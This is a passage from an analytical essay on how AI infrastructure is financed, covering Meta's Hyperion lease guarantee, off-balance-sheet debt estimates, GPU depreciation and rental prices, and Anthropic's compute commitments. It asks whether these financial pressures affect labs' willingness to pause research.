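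Meta, which will be the only tenant, has signed up for five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049, when the debt falls due. At each renewal Meta can give up part or all of the campus. The venture must then put that space up for sale, and if it sells for less than a minimum set in the contract, Meta pays the difference. This residual value guarantee gives lenders most of the security of a 20-year lease.

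The $27 billion debt stays off Meta's accounts because Beignet owes it and Meta owns only a fifth of Beignet. Meta's own commitments stay off its balance sheet because American accounting rules treat a lease as a debt only when it begins, and include later renewals only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew. A residual value guarantee is recorded only once a payment becomes probable. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two obligations is certain to fall due, because Meta must either renew the lease or face the guarantee.

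Suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when the guaranteed minimum is $20 billion, and the campus sells for $12 billion. Meta pays the $8 billion difference. If the minimum covers only the outstanding debt, the lenders get their money back and the venture's owners, chiefly Blue Owl, lose their stake. The lenders lose money only if Meta cannot pay. That is unlikely, but Meta would have the most reason to leave when demand for AI was weak, which is also when the campus would sell for the least.

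The guarantee could also affect what Meta does with capacity it no longer needs. If rent for another four years came to $12 billion, leaving would save Meta only $4 billion after the $8 billion payment, not counting what it might owe at the next renewal. Meta would then be better off staying if it could find any use for the campus worth more than $4 billion after running costs and new chips. Research might easily be worth that much, even if it wasn't worth the full rent. The deal therefore gives Meta a reason to do more research in a slump but, as with idle chips, no reason to skip a safeguard.

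Hyperion is weaker evidence that delay is expensive. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures put the cost of 2 gigawatts at about $26 billion for buildings and power supply and about $56 billion for computing equipment. The original $30 billion would therefore roughly cover the long-lived buildings and power supply, but not the chips. ServerNews' *Американские ИИ-гиганты задолжали гораздо больше, чем отражено в их отчётности* (2026), a Russian report on an analysis by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says that Meta now expects total investment in the site to exceed $50 billion.

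Beignet's debt pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The extra interest comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta covers it through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it like a fast-growing software company and might value it less if it reported heavy debts. If he is right, Meta's managers will pay billions to protect the share price, as Stein's model predicts, even though Meta has no difficulty borrowing.

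### Other ways of borrowing

Hepp's article gives a size for each of the main ways of financing AI infrastructure with debt.

| Type of debt | Amount | What repays the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | About $520 billion | The company's whole income |
| Loans for particular data centres | About $250 billion | Rent from the tenants |
| Private credit | About $200 billion (his own estimate) | Depends on the deal |
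| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | About $60 billion | Income from a pool of assets |
| Specialist compute firms' loans secured on chips and other assets | About $35 billion | Rent, or the sale of the assets |

Together these come to a little over $1 trillion. Nearly half is ordinary company debt, which a hyperscaler can repay with revenue from advertising, software or retail. Only about 3 percent is loans secured on chips, so the lenders most exposed to falling chip prices hold a small share of the debt.

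Private credit means loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the BIS found in *Financing the AI boom* that private credit loans to AI-related firms average $169 million, nearly twice the size of loans to other firms, and last 4.7 years. Lenders charge AI-related firms 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other firms. If lenders expected AI-related firms to take excessive risks, as they might under Jensen and Meckling's theory, they would charge them more. But the data cover all kinds of AI, cloud and data companies, so they are weak evidence about lending to the few labs that could automate their own research.

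Suppliers also use their own credit to help customers borrow. According to Hepp, nobody can reliably measure the total amount of this support, but some individual promises are public. In September 2025, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia agreed to buy any data centre capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, until early 2032. CoreWeave can show that promise to its lenders, whose repayment then depends less on CoreWeave finding customers.

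A larger deal followed in June 2026, when the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle to borrow $35 billion, as much as the whole category of chip-backed loans in the table. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall between the sale price and the outstanding debt. Because of that promise, lenders holding the safest debt charged little more than they would charge Broadcom itself, while holders of the riskier notes depend on the value of the chips.

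Alphabet has made even larger promises. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing includes $98.5 billion of guarantees covering other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet must pay if the tenants of those buildings do not. It also sells its own AI chips, and Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, accounts for $16.8 billion of its order book. Like Lucent in the 1990s, Alphabet now has a financial interest in some of its own customers.

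Supplier guarantees are most likely to fail in a slump. If AI companies stopped paying for chips, Broadcom would face claims on its guarantee just as its own sales collapsed. Guarantees also make lenders less likely to restrain a lab, because a lender who expects Broadcom to cover any loss has little reason to ask how Anthropic supervises its research. Broadcom does have a reason to ask, but it also wants to sell more chips.

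### Why estimates of hidden debt differ

Published estimates of what the industry owes range from about $200 billion to $1.65 trillion, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| BIS economists, January 2026 | Over $200 billion | Private credit to AI, cloud and data firms |
| Moody's, early 2026 | $660 billion | Hyperscalers' leases that are not on their balance sheets |
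| S&P, 2026 | About $675 billion | Leases hyperscalers have signed but not yet begun |
| Nikkei, July 2026 | $1.65 trillion | Five hyperscalers' future leases, plus chips and servers on order |

The BIS figure is the smallest because it covers only one kind of lender. It also measures money borrowers have already received, while the other three measure payments companies have promised to make later. The credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P report similar figures because both count leases. Moody's puts the hyperscalers' total lease commitments at $970 billion, of which $310 billion is already on their balance sheets.

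Nikkei's total is about $1 trillion higher than either agency's, probably in large part because it includes undelivered orders. By its count, these off-balance-sheet commitments grew eightfold in four years and now exceed the $1.35 trillion of debt that the five companies report. It counts $420 billion for Meta, three times what Meta has on its balance sheet, and $273.3 billion for Oracle.

An order for chips is a promise to pay, but it differs from a loan because the company gets something new in return. A data centre lease is more like a take-or-pay contract, in which the buyer owes payment whether or not it uses what it contracted for. The $660 billion to $675 billion of leases is therefore a better starting point than Nikkei's total for the claim that fixed payments put pressure on AI labs. But hyperscalers owe this money, so a lab feels the pressure only if it belongs to a hyperscaler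 or rents from one.

Totals for these companies' commitments depend heavily on what is counted. Alphabet's filing for September lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not started, which together equal nearly two thirds of Nikkei's total for all five companies. But the purchase commitments also cover electricity and video rights, which Alphabet would need even without an AI business. Alphabet may also have signed large contracts after Nikkei did its analysis.

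Adding the estimates together would count some obligations twice. Beignet's $27 billion appears as debt in one set of figures, and the rent Meta will pay to service it appears in another. The same is true of any data centre that a developer builds with borrowed money and leases to a hyperscaler.

Forecasts also differ. Aldasoro and colleagues expect private credit to AI firms to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, assuming that lending grows in line with AI investment. Morgan Stanley, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, expects about $800 billion of private credit for hyperscalers' computing needs between 2025 and 2028. The bank estimated how much of the build-out's projected cost of about $2.9 trillion outside investors would have to supply, so its figure will be too high if companies build less than they have announced.

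### The fall in share prices in autumn 2026

Investors' doubts about AI spending lowered some companies' share prices much more than others' in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 9.8 percent in late trading after it published its results. 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) reports that Alphabet's revenue, adjusted profit and free cash flow all missed forecasts. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in late trading the next day. Shares in neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which have no other large business to support them, fell much further over the month.

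Meta's shares rose 6.7 percent after its results, even though its free cash flow had turned negative and it had raised its minimum planned spending for 2026 from $130 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft's rose 2.9 percent. Both companies had beaten revenue forecasts, which suggests that investors objected less to the spending than to spending without enough sales to justify it.

The companies barely changed their plans. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon kept its 2026 spending plan at $220 billion, after raising it from $200 billion during the year. Alphabet would have to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan, up from $51.4 billion in the third. Microsoft is the only possible exception. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) gives its forecast for the year as about $170 billion, while 财联社 puts an earlier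 forecast at $175 billion. If both forecasts cover the same twelve months, Microsoft has cut its plan by about 3 percent.

These plans are poor evidence of how companies respond to a falling share price, because Amazon and Alphabet announced theirs before investors had reacted to the results. Oracle is better evidence. By 10 September its shares had fallen about 22 percent since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen about 11 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Oracle kept its spending plans but found others to pay for more of its growth, saying that more than $30 billion of new AI contracts would require no extra capital from it.

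Oracle's response matters for AI labs because they are among its customers. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. A customer that prepays, or buys its own chips, takes on risk that Oracle would otherwise carry. A cloud company under financial pressure can therefore pass some of that pressure to a lab through the terms of their next contract, even if the company's lenders and shareholders never speak to the lab's leaders.

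### Profits outside AI

Most hyperscalers make large profits from other businesses, so a loss on AI might hurt their shareholders without threatening the companies themselves. Hepp's stress test supports this view, estimating that a severe fall would reduce the value of AI-linked shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion but cause only $60 billion to $140 billion of losses on loans. A fall in share price does not by itself make a company default, and a data centre's owner can keep repaying its debts if the tenant keeps paying rent.

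Alphabet could survive a very bad outcome. Its services division, which includes Search and YouTube, made a pre-tax operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter, or about $157 billion a year. If Alphabet's $924.4 billion of purchase commitments fell due evenly over six years and it earned nothing from the purchases, it would owe about $154 billion a year, slightly less than that profit. This scenario is harsher than any likely slump, because the division's profit already accounts for some of those purchases and Alphabet could sell or use much of the rest.

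The argument is somewhat weaker for Amazon. Its businesses outside cloud computing earned $10.3 billion in the quarter, against capital expenditure of $75.9 billion, so they could not fund the build-out for long. But much of Amazon's cloud profit comes from ordinary computing rather than AI, and the company could cut its future spending. Meta is in a stronger position because advertising brings in almost all of its revenue and many of its commitments are spread over decades.

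If four of the five companies can survive a bust, Jensen and Meckling's argument hardly applies to them, because their lenders can expect to be repaid. Stein's argument about share prices still applies, and is more relevant to Alphabet now that it is selling shares instead of buying them.

That change complicates the comparison between Google DeepMind and labs without a rich parent company. Alphabet can still fund DeepMind, but its managers now have more reason to worry about how investors judge their progress in AI. If DeepMind hurries as much as OpenAI, competition is still the more likely explanation, though financial pressure may have contributed at both. Microsoft also develops its own models and still has cash to spare, so it would be a better comparison if those models came to rival the leading ones.

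Profits outside AI do not protect everyone in the chain. Neoclouds sell little besides AI computing, and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company's profits to rely on. In Hepp's stress test, private credit funds would bear the first losses and pass them on to investors such as pension plans and endowments, which have no say in how a lab does its research.

Oracle is the exception among the hyperscalers. It has $125 billion of debt, more than six years of profit at its current rate, and it has less cash and a lower credit rating than its main rivals. Sales of its traditional software fell about 3 percent in the latest quarter. It has $664 billion of signed contracts, but they help only if its customers can pay. Oracle does not develop leading AI models, so it could not rescue itself by automating AI research, but it could demand higher prices or earlier payment from the labs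 that develop those models.

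## How long AI chips keep their value

Cloud companies' reported profits depend partly on a guess about how long their chips will last. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, and its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run. Managers can set the useful life in the accounts longer or shorter than either. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the physical life of a GPU, the main type of AI chip, at seven to nine years. Most companies use five or six years in their accounts, and sceptics argue for three.

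Some sceptics apply a stricter test than whether a chip's revenue covers its running costs. Brightman, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), counts equipment as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs plus the cost of capital and a yearly share of its purchase price. A chip that fails this test would be stranded compute, but it can still be worth running for years because the owner has already paid for it.

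### What a longer life does to profit

Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount against profit each year:

yearly depreciation = (purchase cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers and expects them to be worth nothing at the end of their useful life. If it depreciates them evenly over six years, it records an expense of $16.7 billion a year. Over three years, the expense is $33.3 billion a year. The shorter life therefore lowers pre-tax profit by $16.7 billion in each of the first three years and raises it by the same amount in each of the next three. The total expense and the upfront cash payment are the same either way.

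The choice matters more when a company keeps buying servers. The table shows the yearly charge, in billions of dollars, for a company that buys $100 billion worth at the start of every year.

| Year | Charge with a six-year life | Charge with a three-year life | Extra profit from the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
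| 5 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

The advantage disappears in the sixth year only because purchases have stopped growing. A company that buys more every year, as the hyperscalers do, keeps reporting higher profits for as long as the growth lasts.

Zeoli thinks six years is not too long but that reported profits are still too high, because a chip earns most of its money early. If the company charged the $100 billion over six years in the proportions 6:5:4:3:2:1, the first year's charge would be $28.6 billion. That is much closer to the three-year figure than to the $16.7 billion under six-year straight-line depreciation.

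### How companies changed their estimates

Between 2020 and 2024, the largest cloud companies lengthened the useful lives they assign to their servers. Amazon went from three years in 2019 to four in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024, according to theCUBE Research. Alphabet and Microsoft both went from four years to six in 2023. Most of their servers did ordinary computing at the time, so these decisions are weak evidence of how long AI chips keep their value.

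*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) summarises the latest annual reports of five companies, none of which lists AI chips separately from other servers. Behind the Balance Sheet reports that Oracle finished reassessing the useful life of its servers in the summer of 2024. Oracle now depreciates them over six years, up from five.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Reported effect |
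|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Some equipment cut from six to five, January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Four to six, 2023 | |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six, 2023 | |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment raised to 5.5, January 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Oracle | Six years | Five to six, mid-2024 | |
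| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six, January 2023 | $20 million lower expenses in 2023 |

Amazon is the only one of the six companies whose latest change shortened its estimate of how long servers last. It cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI and machine learning. On the same day, Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit. The two companies were buying similar equipment in the same market, so at least one of them probably made a poor estimate, unless they use their chips very differently.

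Amazon's cut was also small. An extra $1.4 billion a year in depreciation implies that Amazon shortened the life of about $42 billion of equipment from six years to five if the equipment was new, or of less if it was older. Amazon spent about five times that $42 billion on property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2026.

In July 2026, Microsoft raised the useful life of its data centres and office buildings from 15 years to 25, but the change did not affect chips. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected only a "minimal benefit" to operating profit this financial year (Lair, 2026, *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI*).

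### Burry's charge and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, says that the big technology companies inflate their earnings by overstating how long their chips last. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) cites his estimate that the largest of them will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of what the five hyperscalers earn at their current rate.

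Burry made his estimate in late 2025, and spending has risen since. The hyperscalers plan to spend about $820 billion this year. If two thirds of that goes on computing equipment, as at Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, a three-year life instead of a six-year one would add about $91 billion a year to depreciation from this year's purchases alone, once the equipment is in use.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called his company's chips durable, productive assets in high demand among renters. Both men have an obvious interest in chips having long useful lives.

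Rajgopal, an accounting professor, thinks that old chips still working doesn't prove that the accounts spread their cost correctly, and that a chip with a sensible useful life can still be a bad investment. He adds that Nvidia's frequent new releases don't prove Burry right either, because a company can replace its chips quickly even when the old ones have kept their value.

Accounting rules will not quickly settle how long AI chips keep their value. Under American rules, a company writes down equipment only if the total undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than its book value. Suppose a group of chips has a book value of $10 billion and should bring in $10.5 billion in equal amounts over four years. The company would not write the chips down, even though at a 10 percent discount rate that cash is worth only $8.3 billion today. Compute could therefore be stranded for some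 time before any company reported a loss on it.

### Chips rarely break

The evidence on physical failure gives Burry little support. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli reports that neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. But these ages are counted from launch, so chips installed later were in use for less time.

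NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, had to replace 0.36 percent of its Nvidia A100 cards a year and 0.82 percent of its newer H100s. A widely quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year counts interruptions, most of which a restart fixes. That figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, where faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days.

The H100 failure rate is based on two broken cards, too few to rule out a true rate of 3 percent a year. Even at 3 percent, five in six chips would still work after six years, so the argument is about what working chips can earn.

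### Old chips became more valuable in 2026

Nvidia's main AI chips, from oldest to newest, are the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation, and the GB300 combines B300 chips with ordinary processors. Owners rent these chips out by the hour, and the rent for an old chip is the best public evidence of its economic life.

Chip rents fell in 2025, as Burry would expect. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that this was true of every type of chip. The rent for an H100 had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October, according to Parameter.

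Then AI companies ran short of compute, and the rent for an H100 rose to $2.35 an hour by spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described how hard it was to rent a cluster of chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some customers had paid more than the current rate to reserve chips for later.

On 7 September, renting an H100 on the compute marketplace Ornn cost $3.28 an hour, 22 percent more than a month earlier. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75 on the same day. The H100's rise from $1.70 is approximate because the price indexes may not measure quite the same thing. Still, the four-year-old design was renting for far more than it had at three years old, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year economic life.

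Current rents are also high compared with what new chips cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus has $5.6 billion of computing equipment in about 1,170 racks, each holding 72 GB300 chips. That works out at about $66,000 a chip, or $1.26 an hour over six years of constant use and $2.53 over three. Electricity adds only about 16 cents an hour, at the price implied by Epoch AI's cost model. In July 2026 a GB300 rented for about $4 an hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract. Even if the chip lasted only three years, the six-year rent would leave $1.47 an hour for the building, power, staff and interest. But it would leave very little profit if the chip were idle a third of the time.

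### Lenders avoid betting on old chips

Resale prices would be a more direct test than rents, but few owners sell. Rajgopal calls the market for used AI chips thin, and prices can swing with shortages and gluts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, points out that racks rarely move after installation, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale, do not let them sell servers in the ordinary course of business. An old chip's value therefore depends on what customers will pay to rent it when its first contract ends. Most five-year contracts for AI chips have not ended yet.

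Lenders structure their loans so that they seldom have to guess how long the chips will keep their value. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) describe the usual terms in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. A highly rated customer signs a five-year take-or-pay contract, and the lender advances 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the chips. For at least the early years, lenders also want a project's cash flow to be 1.3 times its loan payments or more, so that it could fall 23 percent before the borrower missed a payment.

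Suppose a lender advances $75 for every $100 of chips and is repaid the principal in equal installments over five years. After three years, the borrower still owes $30. The chips would have a book value of $50 if depreciated over six years and zero if depreciated over three. If the customer and the borrower both failed at that point and Burry was right, the lender could lose the whole $30. If the customer keeps paying, the borrower can repay the loan whether or not Burry is right.

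CoreWeave has borrowed at much lower rates when a customer's contract backs the debt. It paid 5.9 percent on an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta, only about 0.9 percentage points more than Meta would pay. Its bonds without such backing yielded about 10 percent in July. By early November their yield had risen to 15 to 16 percent, as Rike and Buchanan report, although chip rents were close to their highest of the year. Buyers of those bonds must have doubted that such rents would last, or that CoreWeave would survive to collect them.

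Nvidia now offers neoclouds guarantees like its promise to CoreWeave, so that they can borrow without a large customer. The guarantees typically last six years at prices agreed in advance, and Nvidia takes a share of any higher rent the neocloud earns. In an example that Nishball and colleagues place at the low end, the guaranteed price for a GB300 starts at $3.68 an hour and averages $2.36. At those prices the neocloud can repay its loan but earns almost nothing for its shareholders. Nvidia is thus willing to guarantee rent on the chips for six years, but at about a third of the July rent for a one-year contract. The guarantees also help Nvidia sell more chips.

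### How a shortage protects old chips

Customers pay for the work a chip does, so they bid for old chips when they can't get enough new ones. When new chips become plentiful, the rent for old ones has to fall until the same work costs about as much on either. A shortage also keeps old chips in use. An owner with limited electricity would normally replace them with better ones, but can't until those arrive.

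The table uses invented prices to show what happens to three generations of chips when the price of a unit of work falls.

| | Old chip | Middle chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done per hour | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
| Running cost per hour | $0.50 | $0.70 | $1.00 |
| Running cost plus purchase cost and interest | $1.50 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Rent when work sells for $3 a unit | $3.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
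| Rent when work sells for $1 a unit | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Rent when work sells for $0.40 a unit | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.60 |

At $3 a unit, all three chips make a profit. At $1, all three are still worth running, but none earns back its cost, so a single fall in price strands every generation at once. At 40 cents, the owner switches off the old chip and runs the other two at a loss. A steady fall in price would do much less harm, because the old chip would have earned good rents for years before the new one arrived.

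A company that bought $100 billion of servers at the start of each of three years, and depreciated them evenly over six years, would still have $200 billion of them on its books at the end of the third year. A sudden glut would reduce the value of all three years' purchases, and the company might default if it had borrowed to buy them.

A glut could come from either supply or demand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a June estimate by JPMorgan that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Shipments in 2027 would nearly equal those of 2025 and 2026 combined, and each newer chip does more work. Demand would have to grow very quickly to keep rents at their current level.

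Between late August and late November, rents for the B200 chip rose 48 percent while Anthropic's price per token fell 49 percent. Cheaper AI seems to have increased use enough to make chips more valuable. This is only three months of evidence, though, and much of the demand comes from AI labs that spend investors' money.

### The first signs of a surplus

Rents began to fall in the autumn. In late November SpaceX, which rents chips in its AI data centres to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price.

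| Chips | Fall in rent | Period |
|---|---|---|
| B300, deals tracked by Ornn | 24% | Mid-October to late November |
| H200, deals tracked by Ornn | 16% | Early to late November |
| B200, deals tracked by Ornn | 9% | Early to late November |
| B300 and GB300, contracts tracked by SemiAnalysis | 10% | November |
| Small Blackwell clusters at SpaceX | 20–35% | Late November |

The November price fall was the first monthly fall on record for most of the B300 and GB300 contracts that SemiAnalysis tracks. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weak demand. Nvidia's partners are adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts. New American export rules also mean that about 300 megawatts previously rented to foreign customers needs new customers.

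Musk replied that there are now two markets, with rents still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower networks. He sells compute, so he has a reason to say prices are rising, but he is also trying to rent more of it. SpaceX wants GB300s that are already running so that it can use them to serve Grok users and keep one of its own data centres for training.

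Prices also fell from very high levels. Even after its 16 percent drop, the H200 rented for $6.53 an hour in late November, up from $4.56 in early September. The $5 that SpaceX is asking for Anthropic's old chips is also more than the September price. SpaceX's reduced rent for small Blackwell clusters is about four times the hourly cost of a GB300 over a three-year life, before power and other expenses.

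Compute is therefore still scarce overall, though less so than in October. Large amounts of compute could become stranded but have not yet, though small amounts may already be stranded. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' accounts of AI startups that rented too much. A startup that signed its contract in spring could probably sublet its servers at a profit. One that rented B300s at the October peak would lose about a quarter of its rent if it sublet them at November prices.

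A wider glut of chips would make it more costly for an AI lab to pause research, because customers and subtenants would pay less for the chips the pause freed.

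## What AI labs owe for computing power and who can press them

A lab can pause research cheaply only if it can sell the freed compute or stop paying for it. Outsiders can now check this for one lab, Anthropic, which had to publish its compute commitments before listing its shares in November 2026. It was the first major AI lab to go public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

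### Anthropic's bills, income and cash

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

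Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its net loss for the same period was $104 billion, mostly because of an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, its accounts recorded the rise in the notes' value as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes this effect, was $693 million in the first half, according to a news report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*, and $567 million in the third quarter.

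Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on two costs, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter.

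Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to spend. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the remaining revenue from signed contracts as of June at about $10.8 billion, less than a sixth of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year.

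But Anthropic has a great deal of cash. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its initial public offering at first raised $81.3 billion. The banks running the offering then bought another 147 million shares at $83 each, which had brought the total to $93.5 billion by the time Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders received the rest. A private sale of non-voting shares added $26.0 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

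Together these sums come to almost $250 billion, before the costs of the sale and any change in cash since September. Anthropic could pay the coming year's commitments three and a half times over without earning anything. In six months without sales, its commitments would use up about $35 billion, or 14 percent of its cash, and it would also have to pay staff. Risk-shifting requires a real chance of default, and Anthropic is not close to one now.

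The bills look harder to pay in later years. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's bill, the rest averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter rate. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic would take in $193.6 billion over the next four quarters if it kept growing at its third-quarter pace, but only $81.7 billion if growth continued to slow. Even then, it could pay its bills for a couple of years by drawing on its cash.

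Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Even if those forecasts are well calibrated, revenue has roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling below that plan.

### Which payments Anthropic could stop

The $900.9 billion includes both firm obligations and agreements that Anthropic may never have to pay in full. The table covers the largest agreements with published terms. It draws on *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and on later figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

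| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
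| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others (Google's TPU chips) | $125–150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Cost depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions |

The first three are take-or-pay contracts. If Anthropic had spent only $90 billion with Google by July 2033, it would still owe the other $31.3 billion, subject to some exceptions. The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations, so the estimate would be on top of the $900.9 billion.

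The SpaceX agreement is much easier to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the companies had raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. They had agreed that neither could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. If Anthropic gave notice on both as soon as it could, it would pay SpaceX at most $18.6 billion between December and the end of May, less than a sixth of the headline figure.

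SpaceX can also end the agreement at three months' notice, so Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute to a company that trains rival models. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said his company asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had listed by early November, $213.8 billion was for arrangements that carry a right to cancel or depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of an agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its site. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount falls due in the first year, so the total overstates Anthropic's long-term obligations much more than its near-term ones.

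Leases make up much of the long tail of commitments. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the company's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Like Meta's payments for Hyperion, the leases stay off the balance sheet until they begin.

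Anthropic tries to secure data centre space early and order chips later, when it is surer of its needs. It therefore runs a greater risk of being left with buildings it doesn't need than with chips it doesn't need. Buildings and power connections lose little value over a six-month delay. The second link in the chain, that delay is expensive because hardware ages fast, is therefore weaker for the part of the bill that Anthropic has not yet tied to particular chips.

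### Paying for compute during a safety pause

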